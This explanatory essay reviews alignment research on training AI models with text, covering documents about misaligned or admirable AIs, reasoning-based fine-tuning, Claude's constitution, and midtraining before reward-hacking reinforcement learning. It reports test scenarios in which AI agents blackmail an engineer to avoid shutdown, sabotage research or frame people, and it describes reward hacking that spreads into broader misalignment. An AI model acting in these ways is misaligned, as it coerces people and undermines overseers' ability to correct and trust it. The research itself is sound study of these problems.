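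Training a model on descriptions of bad behavior may teach it that behavior. *Social Priors* (2026) cites evidence that models can adopt claims even when the training documents say the claims are false. A document that warns against AI deception might therefore still teach a model that AIs deceive. The scores for filtered data also suggest that ordinary writing about AI does some harm.

But the documents about badly behaved AIs had surprisingly little effect. Even after training on thousands of documents about each situation, the model chose the misaligned option 51% of the time. A model that ignored the scenarios would choose it 50% of the time, so this score doesn't show a preference for misbehavior. After post-training, this model was also less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text. However, when Tice and colleagues added the same kind of documents only near the end of base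 training, the effect was larger and survived post-training, so developers can't assume that such text is harmless.

Adding good examples also worked much better than removing bad ones. The researchers point out that many of their positive documents show an AI considering a harmful action and deciding against it, a choice that a model trained on almost no text about AI has never seen.

The benefit of the positive documents survived post-training on about two million conversations and a further round of preference training. With a system prompt that asked for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on them chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model pretrained on ordinary text. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of base training worked almost as well, with a rate of 15.2% after post-training, against 13.2% when they were present throughout.

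The models lost some ability. Their average score over seven tests fell from 49% to between 45% and 47%, and their score on a test of physical common sense fell from 66% to 55% when the documents were included throughout training. The instruction-following score stayed about the same. Each condition had only one training run, so some of these differences may be chance. The bigger limitation is that choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well over a long task, which models of this size can't do.

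### Reasons compared with examples

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares several kinds of training text on a more realistic problem. In Anthropic's tests, an AI agent in a fictional company can do something unethical to reach its goal, such as blackmailing an engineer who plans to shut it down, sabotaging research, or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 acted unethically 22% of the time on average. Anthropic fine-tuned it on different datasets to see which would reduce this behavior.

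| Further training data | Tokens (millions) | Takes the bait (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22 |
| Similar situations in which the assistant declines the bait | 30 | 15 |
| Similar situations in which it declines and reasons about its values | about 30 | about 3 |
| More data of the same kind, with reasoning | about 85 | about 1 |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 | about 1 |

The assistant behaved well in every transcript in the second and third rows, so its actions can't explain the improvement from 15% to 3%. The researchers used context distillation again, with written values as the context. To get transcripts with more ethical reasoning, they added instructions to the system prompt, such as to be open about uncertainty and to oppose deception, then deleted these instructions before training.

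The advice data is more impressive because it looks so different from the test. The user has the dilemma, and the assistant only talks about it and has no tools. To make this data, a model drafted each answer and then rewrote it using the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution. Without the rewrite, the rate was 19%, so nearly all of the improvement came from revising the answers to fit a written principle, much as in Constitutional AI.

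Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the principles behind good behavior can work better than demonstrations alone, and that doing both works best. The results support this only indirectly, since every row of the table consists of examples and the comparison is between those that include reasons and those that don't. The added instructions may also have changed more than the amount of reasoning, for instance by making the assistant more cautious. Sonnet 4 was already a finished assistant, so the experiment shows that language is useful in training, but not how much a base model would gain from it.

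### The constitution as something to read

The constitution used in those rewrites is an attempt to align a model in natural language. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in January 2026, describes itself as a detailed account of the values and behavior that the company intends Claude to have. Anthropic says that it wrote the document primarily for Claude, and that all other training should be consistent with it. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) puts its length at over 35,000 tokens, about 35 times that of URIAL's prompt. *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (Axios, 2026) reports that the earlier version focused on explicit principles, while the new one relies more on judgment about the situation.

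Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic uses the constitution in several ways during training, including to generate synthetic data and to rank responses. Ranking converts the constitution's written guidance into a score, as in the last step of Constitutional AI.

Before Anthropic published the document, a user got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite much of it, although it wasn't in the prompt. This shows that training can put a text into a model's weights, but a model can memorize a description of good values without adopting them.

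Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, then gave it a small amount of general chat training. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. Adding about 12,000 of them to the other documents reduced misbehavior by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The stories also narrated the AI characters' thoughts, so they could explain the characters' choices. It's unclear whether that mattered, or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked.

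The researchers also found that models that remembered the constitution better gave better answers to open-ended questions about values and blackmailed less often. They take this as evidence that the models partly internalized the text. The correlation is weaker evidence than the fall in blackmail, because the models trained on different amounts and kinds of documents, and more training could improve memory and behavior separately.

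To test whether format matters, the researchers turned each document into a chat in which a user asks a question and the assistant answers with the document's content. Models trained on the original documents recalled the constitution more accurately than those trained on the chats, made up less about it, and did slightly better on the open-ended questions. They suggest that a base model already learns facts from documents, but if it sees the same unfamiliar claims in an assistant's replies, it may learn instead that the assistant invents things. The results support Yang's view that a model learns best from text like its pretraining data, at least for knowledge.

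This training taught models a good deal about a character called Claude, but they didn't always treat the description as their own, a problem Berglund and colleagues illustrate with an amnesiac actor. Models, even Opus 4.5, gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think. In one test, Sonnet 4 also behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

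### Whether it survives later training

Shaping a base model's character early is useful only if that character survives the reinforcement learning that follows. Kutasov and colleagues tested this on small Claude models and found that the benefit of the constitution documents lasted. But their reinforcement learning was also meant to make the models less harmful, so it pushed in the same direction as the documents.

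A model that learns *reward hacking*, or getting a high score by exploiting flaws in a task, can start to misbehave in unrelated ways. Telling the model during this training that the exploits are acceptable prevents the wider misbehavior, presumably because the model no longer learns to see itself as a cheat. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tried a harder case, testing whether documents could give this protection in advance. They added documents to midtraining that presented reward hacking as acceptable, then used reinforcement learning to teach the models to hack.

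After training on the documents, the models described reward hacking favorably and were more approving of their own hacks, but they still became broadly misaligned. A prompt with the same message during reinforcement learning prevented this misalignment. Documents could predictably steer later learning when they introduced a new association, but their effects were unpredictable when the model already linked two things, such as reward hacking and bad character. Tice and colleagues also found that their documents gave no protection against the broad misalignment caused by later training on narrowly harmful data.

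Developers could easily miss this failure. If they asked the model about its beliefs before starting reinforcement learning, it would give the answers the documents had taught it.
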